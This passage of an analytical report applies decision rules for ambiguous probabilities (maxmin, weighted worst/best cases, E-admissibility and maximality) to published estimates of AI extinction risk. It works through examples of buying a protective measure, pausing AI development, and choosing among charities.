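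Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives an event a probability of 0 gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while someone who gives a very rare event 1% loses almost nothing. Reporting a higher number is not necessarily a distortion, because a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for calculating expected losses.

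A credence of exactly 0 has a more basic fault, since no evidence with a finite likelihood ratio can raise it. Eleven independent warning signs, each ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't, would raise a credence of 10^-11 to about 50%, but even a thousand would leave a credence of 0 unchanged. Only three equally strong reassuring signs would lower a credence of 0.999 to about 50%.

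This is a good reason to reject exact zeros as serious credences, whatever one's view of AI. It also supports Grilo's guess that the tournament's zeros stood for tiny probabilities. Nearly all of them came from superforecasters, who presumably know that a probability of zero can't be revised. But the argument doesn't determine what should replace the zeros. If the people who gave them meant something smaller than 10^-11, correcting their answers would widen the working interval in log-odds.

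### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor claim more broadly that no published estimate of AI extinction risk is reliable enough to guide public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement.

Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. For AI extinction, people have drawn comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether they could lose control of it, which are the main sources of uncertainty.

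Scientists can deduce the risk of human extinction from an asteroid even though it has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on future technology and on how governments respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates don't measure the chance of losing control of AI.

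In the tournament, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, for which there are data, but the experts' median for AI extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The experts were therefore not more pessimistic about every risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between AI and asteroids. Scientists can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it, and then calculate how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because making systems controllable is part of making them useful. This also complicates the worked example, in which p is the probability of extinction if nobody acts. Someone who says 1% may be counting on future safety work, in which case their p would be higher than 1%.

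That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the reasons forecasters gave in the tournament were mostly speculation anyone could offer about what a superintelligent AI might want or do. They think a good record of predicting elections would not make a forecaster credible on whether aliens will land next year, and that AI extinction is similarly remote from anything forecasters have practised on. They also warn that future forecasters may start from the tournament's published medians, so a narrower range next time could reflect copying rather than better evidence.

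Their standard is stricter than a private decision-maker needs. They hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain its probabilities to the public. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private bodies. Their argument therefore applies to a government that wants to ban the open release of AI models, but much less to a foundation choosing how to spend its own money.

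AI Impacts answers that governments have no alternative to guessing. Any decision to speed up or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Karger similarly argues for writing the numbers down, because this lets people see where they disagree. In the worked example, a government that compares expected costs and benefits and rejects the measure at a cost of 100 lives is acting as if the probability of extinction were below 1.25%, even if it never states one.

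This reply shows that policymakers can't avoid relying on some estimate, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Putting numbers on vague feelings can also mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once gave 15% as an optimist's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

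Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also have to work well if the risk is high. In the worked example, the measure's value rises from about 80 cents at a risk of 10^-11 to about 80 billion dollars at a risk of 0.999.

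Narayanan and Kapoor defend the asymmetry by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. This is a principle about government power, and someone could accept it whatever they thought of the evidence on AI. It is a strong argument against a ban based on a single disputed probability, but a weaker one against funding safety research, which doesn't restrict anyone.

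## What maxmin recommends

A decision-maker who considers every probability in the working interval possible still has to choose whether to pay for the protective measure. Under maxmin expected utility, they choose the option whose lowest expected utility across that interval is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard mathematical foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989).

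Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour the subject named. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn fits these choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the subject knows too little to form one prior, so considers several and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. If the probability of black in the unknown urn could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected payoff is $0 for either bet on that urn, compared with $50 for a bet on the known urn.

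### The formula and Wald's rule

Let f be an option, u(f) the utility of its outcome, and C the set of priors. The rule gives f the value

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where E_P[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if P is the right prior.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this formula from conditions on preferences, most of which also hold for ordinary expected utility. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone who likes two options equally also likes choosing between them by lottery at least as much as either one. With the unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black is a hedge, because it gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

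They also weaken the usual independence condition, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two is better. They require this only when the third option has the same result in every state of the world, because an uncertain one might hedge one of the two options and not the other. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if applying the maxmin formula with some set C.

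The set C summarises a person's choices and need not match anything experts have said. Nehring (2016) argues that theorems of this kind describe a class of behaviour compactly but do not explain it. Filling C with published estimates of extinction risk therefore needs its own justification. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow C to be read as the set of possible probability distributions in a statistical problem. Their rule then matches the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought this criterion reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

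In its simplest form, Wald's rule judges each option by its worst outcome and uses no probabilities at all. Maxmin turns into this rule when the set is vacuous. An option's expected utility is

(1 − p) × u(survival) + p × u(extinction)

which is a straight line in p. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest point on the line is the utility of whichever outcome is worse. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, describe the same limit in a method for training AI systems to avoid catastrophic errors. When their set of distributions grows to include every possible one, their rule becomes Wald's.

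### The measure and a pause

The measure in the worked example costs 100 lives, or $1 billion, and removes one millionth of the risk. If utility is minus the number of lives lost, both options get worse as p rises, so both do worst at 0.999. The expected losses there are

without the measure: 0.999 × 8,000,000,000 = 7,992,000,000 lives

with the measure: 100 + 0.999999 × 7,992,000,000 = 7,991,992,108 lives

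The worst case is 7,892 lives better with the measure, so maxmin buys it. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer with a credence of 0.999 would do the same, and would also agree with maxmin about every other price. Both would pay up to 7,992 lives, or about $80 billion. The lower end of the interval could be 0, 10^-11 or 0.9 without affecting the decision, and so could the answers in between. Ten thousand more experts at 1% would make no difference. (This result, and the ones below about pausing and about the measure's effectiveness, are derivations from Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula, not published findings.)

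Pausing AI development is a much larger choice with the same structure. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would lose the equivalent of 40 million lives, mostly by delaying medical advances, and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. It would break even at an extinction probability of 5%. Maxmin again uses 0.999, where the expected loss is 7,992 million lives if development continues and about 7,233 million if it pauses. It therefore recommends the pause, and would do so for any loss from pausing below 799 million lives. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the same pause would save about 3 million lives in expectation, compared with the 40 million it would lose.

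But people whose estimates are at the top of the interval may not agree that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk. Yampolskiy's 99.9% applies if someone builds superintelligence. Someone with that view might expect a permanent ban to remove nearly all the danger, but a temporary pause followed by the same development to remove none. If the pause leaves p at 0.999, the worst case of pausing is 40 million lives worse than the worst case of continuing, so maxmin recommends continuing.

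This conclusion partly reflects a crude measure of loss that counts only deaths. If extinction is certain, this measure gives no value to delaying it by a year, although the delay would add 8 billion years of life, as many as in 100 million lives of 80 years each.

### When a pessimist thinks the measure is useless

The protective measure is open to the same reversal. The calculation above assumed that everyone in the set agrees about r, the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. Now let each member of the set have their own p and their own r. Let P₀ be the highest extinction probability that any of them gives without the measure, and P₁ the highest that any of them gives with it. Maxmin buys the measure only if

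c < (P₀ − P₁) × L

so the measure has to lower the highest remaining risk in the set. It can't do that if someone at 0.999 thinks it is useless, because P₁ is then also 0.999.

The table adds one person at a time to a set whose other members all think the measure removes one millionth of the risk.

| Person added | Worst case without the measure (lives) | Worst case with it (lives) | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
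| Nobody | 7,992,000,000 | 7,991,992,108 | Buys |
| At 99.9%, thinks the measure useless | 7,992,000,000 | 7,992,000,100 | Rejects |
| At 99.9%, thinks it raises the risk by one millionth | 7,992,000,000 | 7,992,008,092 | Rejects |
| At 10%, thinks it doubles the risk | 7,992,000,000 | 7,991,992,108 | Buys |

In the second row, the measure makes the worst case worse by exactly its cost, so maxmin would reject it at any price above zero, although it would have accepted it at $80 billion in the first row. Even if the pessimist thinks the measure has some effect, but 80 times less than the others do, maxmin would still reject it at a cost of 100 lives.

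The last row is at least as troubling. The person whose estimate is 10% expects the measure to raise the risk to 20%, which would mean 800 million more deaths in expectation. Maxmin still recommends the measure, because 20% is far below 99.9%. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that restrictions on AI would increase the risk would not affect a maxmin decision unless someone near the top of the interval shared it. It would also make no difference if someone whose estimate was 99.8% thought the measure useless.

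Maxmin rejects the measure even if the loss of 100 lives counts only when humanity survives. Counting the loss this way shrinks the gap in the second row from 100 lives to 0.1, and it might seem less odd than caring about 100 lives in a case where nearly everyone dies.

Wald's rule also rejects the measure if the decision-maker knows nothing about either p or the measure itself. The worst outcome with the measure is then extinction after paying for it, and the worst outcome if they skip it is extinction without that expense. The same reasoning applies to every safeguard that costs something and might fail. The rule favours the measure only if the decision-maker treats r as known and is ignorant about p alone, so its recommendation depends on how finely they divide up the possibilities.

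Insurance economists have found a similar pattern in spending that lowers the probability of a loss, which they call self-protection. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, use a smoother model than maxmin, in which bad priors get extra weight but the worst one alone doesn't determine the choice. In their model, ambiguity aversion generally reduces spending on self-protection if the protection works less well under the priors that make the loss most likely. They contrast this with Arthur Snow's result that ambiguity aversion increases spending when protection cuts every possible probability by the same proportion. Snow's assumption corresponds to a fixed r, and theirs to a set in which the measure is less effective under the more pessimistic priors.

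*Do You Trust Your Insurer?* reaches a related conclusion, that ambiguity aversion reduces how much insurance people want when they are unsure how likely the insurer is to pay. These models have less extreme consequences than maxmin, but they make it hard to dismiss the reversal as a quirk of one formula. Ambiguity aversion supports protection only to the extent that pessimists expect the protection to work.

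### Weighting the worst and best cases

Maxmin depends only on the worst case. A less pessimistic rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, also gives some weight to the best case. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, calls it α-maximin and uses α for the weight on the best case. This report instead uses a for the weight on the worst case and 1 − a for the weight on the best, so a = 1 gives maxmin.

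With r fixed, the best case for both options is at 10^-11 and the worst is at 0.999. Expected losses are straight lines in p, so weighting the two losses has the same effect as using a single probability:

0.999 × a + 10^-11 × (1 − a)

which is almost exactly a.

| Weight on the worst case | Probability the rule acts on | Highest price for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-11 | 80 cents |
| 0.01 | About 1% | About $800 million |
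| 0.1 | About 10% | About $8 billion |
| 0.5 | About 50% | About $40 billion |
| 1 | 99.9% | About $80 billion |

Anyone who gives the worst case a weight above about 1.25% will buy the measure at $1 billion. Buchak counts equal weights on the best and worst cases as neutral towards ambiguity, so a neutral person would act as if the probability of extinction were about 50%. That figure comes almost entirely from the person's attitude to ambiguity. If new evidence raised the lower end of the interval a billionfold, from 10^-11 to 1%, the probability used in the decision would rise only from 0.4995 to 0.5045.

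Evidence that lowers the upper end has more effect, but less than it would have on a single credence. Suppose everyone in the set agrees that some reassuring discovery is 1,000 times as likely if AI will not cause extinction as if it will. Someone with a single credence of 0.4995 would drop to about 0.001. For someone who uses equal weights and the working interval, the upper end would fall from 0.999 to about 0.5, so the probability they act on would fall only to about 0.25. Before the discovery, the two would have made the same choice about the measure at any price. Afterwards, the first would pay at most about $80 million for it, and the second up to about $20 billion.

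The weighted rule's recommendation also reverses. If someone who puts the risk at 0.999 thinks the measure is useless, adopting it makes both the best and the worst case worse by about 100 lives, so the rule recommends against it at every value of a.

### Caution about the world and caution about one's own effect

Maxmin chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of priors is highest. Whichever prior in the set is right, the option's expected utility will be at least that high, and no other option guarantees more. This guarantee is attractive when the loss is irreversible and nobody can say which prior deserves more trust.

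Maxmin also gives an answer where unanimity can't. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes objectively rational preferences, which hold under every prior in the set, from subjectively rational ones, which follow the maxmin rule. The priors in the working interval all lead to the same answer about the measure only at prices below 80 cents or above about $80 billion. Maxmin gives that same answer at those prices and also gives one in between. But the weighted rule does this too, as does picking any one prior from the interval, so the need for an answer doesn't by itself favour maxmin.

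Some people think this kind of caution should make donors avoid funding work on speculative risks such as AI. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider this objection in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they argue that the best thing to do today is usually whatever is best for the far future. Researchers can measure the benefits of malaria bednets fairly well, but the chance that a grant for AI safety will prevent a disaster is largely a guess. A donor who dislikes ambiguity might therefore prefer to fund bednets.

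They reply that this confuses ambiguity about the state of the world with ambiguity about the difference one makes to it. In the worked example, this distinction reverses what maxmin recommends, even if everyone agrees about r. Someone who applies the rule to the state of the world compares total losses, which are worst at 0.999, and adopts the measure. Someone who applies it to their own effect compares the lives the measure saves with the lives it loses. Doing nothing makes a difference of 0 under every prior, while the measure does worst at 10^-11, where it saves almost nobody and loses 100 lives, so this person rejects it.

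Greaves and MacAskill think an altruist should care about the state of the world. In their example with the two urns, someone will already receive $100 if the unknown urn yields a red ball, and can add a bet on black from either urn. Betting on the unknown urn guarantees them $100 in total, while betting on the known one leaves a lowest expected total of $50. The bet that is more ambiguous on its own therefore removes all the ambiguity from the person's situation. Buchak has a similar example for donors who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such a donor may prefer vitamins that work against a disease that may or may not be present to vitamins that improve the health of people who are already well, because the first kind acts as insurance.

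Other arguments also count against caution about one's own effect. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that combining a concern for making a difference with risk aversion can lead someone to reject an option that has at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of overall value. It can also leave a group worse off when all its members choose this way. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post by someone with some sympathy for the approach, objects that the approach favours whatever counts as doing nothing, because almost any action might backfire. The post adds that some of its arguments also apply to ambiguity aversion.

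Greaves and MacAskill doubt that work on extinction risk makes the state of the world more ambiguous. Estimates of near-term extinction risk already run from about 1% to 50% in the sources they cite, and they see no reason why funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would widen that range. This is a good answer to the donor who prefers bednets, but maxmin favours protection only if the protection helps under the worst prior. In the case where a pessimist thinks the measure useless, buying it leaves the spread of expected losses almost unchanged but adds 100 lives to both ends, so maxmin rejects it.

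In any case, Greaves and MacAskill are not defending maxmin, since they agree with the critics who consider ambiguity aversion irrational.

### Control by the most extreme expert

The most common complaint about maxmin is that one person's estimate can determine what it recommends. If the measure cost $79 billion, the equivalent of 7,900 lives, it would cost far more than it saved at either of the tournament's two main medians. Maxmin would still recommend it because of a single estimate of 99.9%.

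A defender of maxmin can reply that, as long as everyone agrees about r, no single estimate changes the result much. Without Yampolskiy's estimate, the interval would end at 92%, and the most that maxmin recommends paying would fall by only 8%, to about $74 billion. To bring it down to $30 billion, the decision-maker would have to exclude every estimate above 37%. But if people disagree about r, one person who puts the risk at 99.9% and thinks the measure useless can reduce the maximum from $80 billion to zero.

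The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Someone who wants the government to buy the measure can help by claiming that the risk is 99.9%. An opponent gains nothing by claiming that it is 10^-11, since maxmin doesn't use the lower end, and would do better to pose as a pessimist who thinks that nothing can help. Asking more people makes both problems worse. With r fixed, a new answer can raise the price that maxmin recommends paying but never lower it, and with r free to vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone whose answer blocks the purchase.

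The better defence is that maxmin doesn't require including every published estimate. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't specify where the set comes from, and a cautious person could use a set running from 0.1% to 10%, which would limit the sacrifice to 800 lives. This answers the charge that maxmin is inherently extreme, but it also makes the decision depend mostly on whose estimates are left out, and the rule offers no guidance on that choice.

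### Changing one's mind

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that maxmin and similar rules lead to absurd behaviour when people get new information between decisions. Their example uses a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. A person can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and a winning bet pays 10. The expected payoff of "red or yellow" is 6.67 under every prior, while that of "black or yellow" could be as low as 3.33, so a maxmin chooser prefers "red or yellow".

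Now the person learns that the ball is not yellow and is allowed to switch bets. Updating every prior by Bayes' rule gives red a probability between 0 and two thirds, and black a probability between one third and 1. Betting on red could now be worth nothing, but betting on black is worth at least 3.33, so the person switches to black. If they paid a small fee to bet on "red or yellow", they end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, though they could have had "black or yellow" for free.

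Someone who foresees the switch can avoid this trap by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow, and might even pay to stay ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should be embarrassed.

Another solution is to stick to the original plan whatever happens, but then money already spent can affect later choices. Suppose that paying 3 in advance raises the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. A maxmin chooser who pays will plan to bet on red, and one who doesn't will plan to bet on black. Once both learn that the ball isn't yellow, they still bet differently, even though their situations differ only by the 3 that one of them can't get back.

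Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but does not find them embarrassing. He argues that a theory can have any two of these features in full, but not all three: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making choices depend only on what is still possible, and ensuring that people carry out their plans. Someone who gives up the third and foresees changing their mind has a reason to avoid information. The information is still valuable, but avoiding it is a way to commit to the plan, and commitment may be worth more. If a person has thought this through and keeps the same preferences, Siniscalchi thinks critics who call them irrational are expressing their own taste.

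Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with commitment. A smoker who throws away the cigarettes is dealing with a craving that reasoning can't remove, whereas people can revise how they represent uncertainty once they see where it leads. Siniscalchi's defence may be good enough for someone betting their own money, but a government that paid not to learn about a risk to its citizens would struggle to justify that decision to them.

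Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a different explanation of why people prefer the known urn. In ordinary life, an opponent can often manipulate unknown odds, and people wrongly apply the same suspicion to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this explanation, worst-case reasoning could still be justified against a real opponent, and some of the people most worried about AI expect it to behave like one.

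None of these reversals arises in the basic worked example. If everyone agrees about r and about how to read new evidence, 0.999 is the worst prior for every plan, so a maxmin decision-maker behaves consistently, like anyone with a single credence of 0.999. Reversals can arise when different options do worst under different priors. Suppose the three colours stand for three ways AI could fail, with the same probabilities as in the urn, and a government can afford either a safeguard against black and yellow failures or one against red and yellow failures. Maxmin would recommend the safeguard against red and yellow failures. If researchers then ruled out yellow failures, it would recommend switching to the other safeguard, even if the government had already paid for the first.

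## What E-admissibility and maximality recommend

Maxmin ranks the options from best to worst. E-admissibility and maximality only divide them into permitted and forbidden, and they may permit several that lead to very different futures. With C as the set of priors and u as utility, the definitions are:

f is E-admissible if, for some P in C, E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every rival g

f is maximal unless, for some rival g, E_P[u(g)] > E_P[u(f)] for every P in C

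An option is E-admissible if it is at least as good as all its rivals under a single prior. It is maximal if, for each rival, it is at least as good under some prior, which can differ from rival to rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but some maximal options are not E-admissible. With only two options, each has just one rival, so the rules always agree.

The two options are to buy the protective measure or not, and the break-even probability of 1.25% lies inside the working interval, so E-admissibility and maximality both permit either option. Both rules also permit either option at any price from 80 cents to about $80 billion, and they permit either pausing or not pausing when a pause breaks even at 5%.

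Troffaes points out that shrinking the set of priors never makes E-admissibility or maximality permit more options. Maxmin lacks this property, and usually selects one option even in complete ignorance. Under E-admissibility and maximality, the lower end of the interval matters as much as the upper end, though it did not affect maxmin's choice when everyone agreed about how well the measure works.

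### When the stakes restore a verdict

The break-even probability, c/(rL), falls as the loss from extinction, L, rises. With c at 100 lives and r at one millionth, it drops below 10^-11 once L exceeds 10^19 lives, and the measure is then worth taking under every prior in the working interval.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, cites two calculations by Nick Bostrom that imply more future people than this. In the conservative one, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies a future population of about 10^16. In the other, Bostrom gives a 1% credence to futures in which people settle other stars and in which minds run on computers. Lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth 10^20 lives, which implies an expected future population of 10^40.

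| Lives lost through extinction | Break-even probability | Lower end at 10^-11 | Lower end at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.25% | Either permitted | Either permitted |
| 10^16 | 10^-8 | Either permitted | Either permitted |
| 10^20 | 10^-12 | Must buy | Either permitted |
| 10^40 | 10^-32 | Must buy | Either permitted |

If 10^20 lives are at stake, even the forecaster whose estimate was 10^-11 should expect the measure to save 1,000 lives and lose 100. If 10^16 lives are at stake, the expected number saved falls to a tenth of a life.

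An admitted answer of exactly 0 removes the verdict at any stakes. Under that prior the measure saves nobody, however many people the future might hold, and still costs 100 lives, so not buying is best. Several tournament participants did answer 0. Excluding exact zeros isn't enough if the set still contains probabilities as close to 0 as anyone likes, because some of them will be below any break-even point. The set needs a definite floor. (These verdicts, like the later ones for the measure, follow from the definitions and are not published findings.)

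The floor of the working interval is one forecaster's answer. If the decision-maker dropped that answer and the next lowest were one in a million, the measure would become compulsory at stakes of only 10^14 lives, which Bostrom's conservative figure exceeds.

The verdict also requires agreement about L. Someone who counts only people now alive would use 8 billion, and someone who discounts the future might use a number not much larger. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an endless future with a constant population and constant living standards is worth about 33 years of the present. If the decision-maker also admits these views about value, the combination of 10^-11 and 8 billion lives makes refusal permissible again.

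### The price of faster growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for the growth that very advanced AI might bring. They do this instead of making the usual estimate of how likely extinction is.

In their model, AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans takes over the main decisions in the economy. In one version, humanity either dies out immediately, with probability q, or enjoys much faster growth for ever. If W₀ is total welfare without the takeover and W₁ is welfare with a successful one, the planner is indifferent when

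W₀ = (1 − q) × W₁

so the highest tolerable probability is 1 − W₀/W₁. The answer depends mostly on a parameter called relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table uses a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75% without one.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest tolerable extinction probability | Verdict with the working interval |
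|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Must build |
| 1 | 45% | Either permitted |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Either permitted |
| 2 | 0.00115% | Either permitted |

The figure of 0.28% comes from the paper's table, which gives 0.0028. Its text prints this as 0.0028%, a hundred times too low.

When risk aversion is above 1, the utility from consumption has an upper limit. At 1.5, a world without the takeover already provides 99.72% of the welfare of the best AI future, so the planner would be risking that welfare to gain the remaining 0.28%. At 0.7 there is no limit, and growth of 30% a year makes the AI future infinitely valuable in the model. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving then justifies building, so building is the better choice at every probability in the working interval.

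Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates from individual behaviour, but they warn that these may not describe how humanity should treat its own extinction. With any such value, the planner's threshold lies inside the working interval, so E-admissibility and maximality permit both building and not building.

A single estimate would often make the choice clearer. The superforecasters were the less worried of the tournament's two main groups, but their median of 0.38% is still above the 0.28% threshold, so a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 who adopted it would decline to build. That median is an overall probability by 2100, and the probability given a takeover should be higher. With the full range of estimates, the planner is undecided because the range includes the very lowest answers.

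The same planner would accept certain extinction 196 years after a takeover, because at a 3% discount rate anything that far away hardly counts. Someone who cares about 10^16 future lives could not accept that, so the figures in the table shouldn't be combined with Bostrom's.

### Build, stop or hedge

The two rules can differ only when there are at least three options. Suppose a government can build advanced AI, stop it, or hedge with a slow and restricted programme. Building is worth 1 if AI is safe and 0 if it is not, and stopping is worth the reverse. The hedge is worth 0.4 in both cases. Schervish and colleagues use these payoffs in an abstract example, with probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75.

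Let p be the probability that AI is not safe, and let it range over the working interval.

| Option | Expected utility | Lowest value | Best for some p? | Beaten by one rival for every p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 − p | 0.001 | Yes, up to 0.5 | No |
| Stop | p | 10^-11 | Yes, from 0.5 up | No |
| Hedge | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | No |

Whatever p is, either building or stopping is worth at least 0.5, more than the hedge, so E-admissibility rules out the hedge. But building is worse than the hedge when p is above 0.6, and stopping is worse when p is below 0.4. Neither is better than the hedge across the whole interval, so maximality permits the hedge. Maxmin selects it because its lowest value, 0.4, is higher than the lowest value of either building or stopping.

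A wider interval makes this result more extreme. With probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75, maximality permits the hedge only if it is worth at least 0.25. With the working interval, which runs from one expert's estimate of 10^-11 to another's of 99.9%, maximality would permit a hedge worth 0.002, or one five-hundredth of the possible benefit, and maxmin would still select it.

Now let the government toss a fair coin and build on heads or stop on tails. The expected utility of this plan is

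0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.5

for every p. It beats the hedge under every prior, so maximality forbids the hedge too. Maxmin switches to the coin. The coin needn't be fair, since any chance of building between 40% and 60% would do.

Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem of Walley's that covers such cases. E-admissibility and maximality permit the same choices if the decision-maker can randomise freely among the options and the set of priors is convex and includes its end points. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin, one of which pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Maximality permits this bet, although picking randomly between two of the others, with chances of 20% and 80%, has an expected payoff of 2.4 on either heads or tails. Troffaes treats this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, which never permits an option that a lottery among the others would beat in this way.

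A government would find it hard to use that lottery. Once the coin lands on heads, the government faces a choice between building and hedging, and neither is better under every prior. If it is free to reconsider, it can still choose the hedge. The lottery rules out the hedge only if the government binds itself to the result, and citizens might reasonably object to settling the matter by chance.

Mogensen prefers maximality, partly arguing that it can accommodate the usual two choices with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, while E-admissibility can't because no single probability makes both choices strictly better. This argument is weak. Each choice has only two options, so the two rules agree when the choices are taken separately. If someone makes both choices as a single plan, the plan ties for best when black has probability one third, so E-admissibility permits it too.

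Mogensen's other argument is stronger. Under E-admissibility, how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available. The government may choose the hedge when the only alternative is building, and also when the only alternative is stopping, but not when it can do either. This is less odd than it looks, because people who put p above 0.6 prefer the hedge to building but prefer stopping to both. When all three options are available, nobody in the set ranks the hedge first.

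The hedge may still be everyone's second choice. The expert who estimates the risk at 0.999 values stopping at 0.999, the hedge at 0.4 and building at 0.001. The expert who estimates it at 10^-11 ranks building first and stopping last, with the hedge again in the middle. A government seeking a compromise between them could reasonably want a rule that allows the hedge, but E-admissibility is the better rule for a person trying to act on the best available probability, who has no need to compromise.

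### When the direction of the effect is unknown

High stakes made the measure compulsory only because everyone in the set agreed that it reduces the risk. Mogensen's main argument is about choices where people disagree even about whether an action reduces the risk.

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation achieves something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 per wish. If a donor considers only these direct effects, the Against Malaria Foundation seems the easy choice.

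But saving children also changes the size of the population, and studies disagree about how much, because parents have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population could damage the environment or produce more inventions, and either might slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, raising that chance by one in 10^16 cancels the benefit of saving one life. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out such a change, so Mogensen thinks a reasonable set of priors will include some that favour Make-A-Wish. Maximality then permits even a donor who cares only about doing the most good to give to either charity.

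The same reasoning can undo the verdict on the protective measure. Suppose 10^20 lives are at stake and one person in the set, who puts the risk at 1%, thinks the measure would increase that risk by a billionth of its present size. That person expects the measure to result in the loss of a billion lives, so refusing it becomes permissible again. Raising L strengthens their objection. Under maxmin, this person's view would not have mattered, because their estimate is far from the top of the interval, but under E-admissibility and maximality a dissenter anywhere in the set can make refusal permissible.

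Mogensen applies the point to work on existential risk, including risk from AI, and doubts that maximality would require anyone to fund such work, because there is little evidence that it succeeds. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk, so there is already a prior that counts against a pause.

The argument depends on whether a reasonable person has to allow such priors. Mogensen offers no proof and relies largely on the intuition that long-run effects are too obscure to rule them out. The intuition is persuasive for bednets, which nobody designed to prevent extinction and whose effect on it nobody has measured. It is less persuasive for a measure aimed directly at a known cause of extinction, though targeting that cause is not evidence that the measure works. Mogensen claims only that nobody has shown maximality to be wrong, and is inclined to believe that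 the usual recommendations of effective altruists are true.

E-admissibility might forbid the gift to Make-A-Wish once more charities are available. Someone who thinks bednets do harm by increasing the population should prefer supporting family planning to granting wishes. If every prior that counts against bednets similarly favours some other charity over Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish, like the hedge, is not best under any prior. Mogensen is unsure that suitable alternatives exist, since family planning programmes can also fail or have side effects.

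### Veto by one estimate

Anthony DiGiovanni has extended the argument about cluelessness in a series of posts on "unawareness", the problem that people haven't thought of many of the outcomes that matter. DiGiovanni concludes that an impartial altruist has no reason to favour one strategy over another. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a competition essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of this but attributes the conclusion to maximality, which lets a single outlying prior block a verdict that all the others support.

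If the protective measure cost one dollar, buying it would lose 20 cents under the prior of 10^-11 and gain nearly $80 billion under the prior of 0.999. Both rules would permit the government to refuse it at any price from one dollar to $80 billion, but would require the government to buy it at 79 cents.

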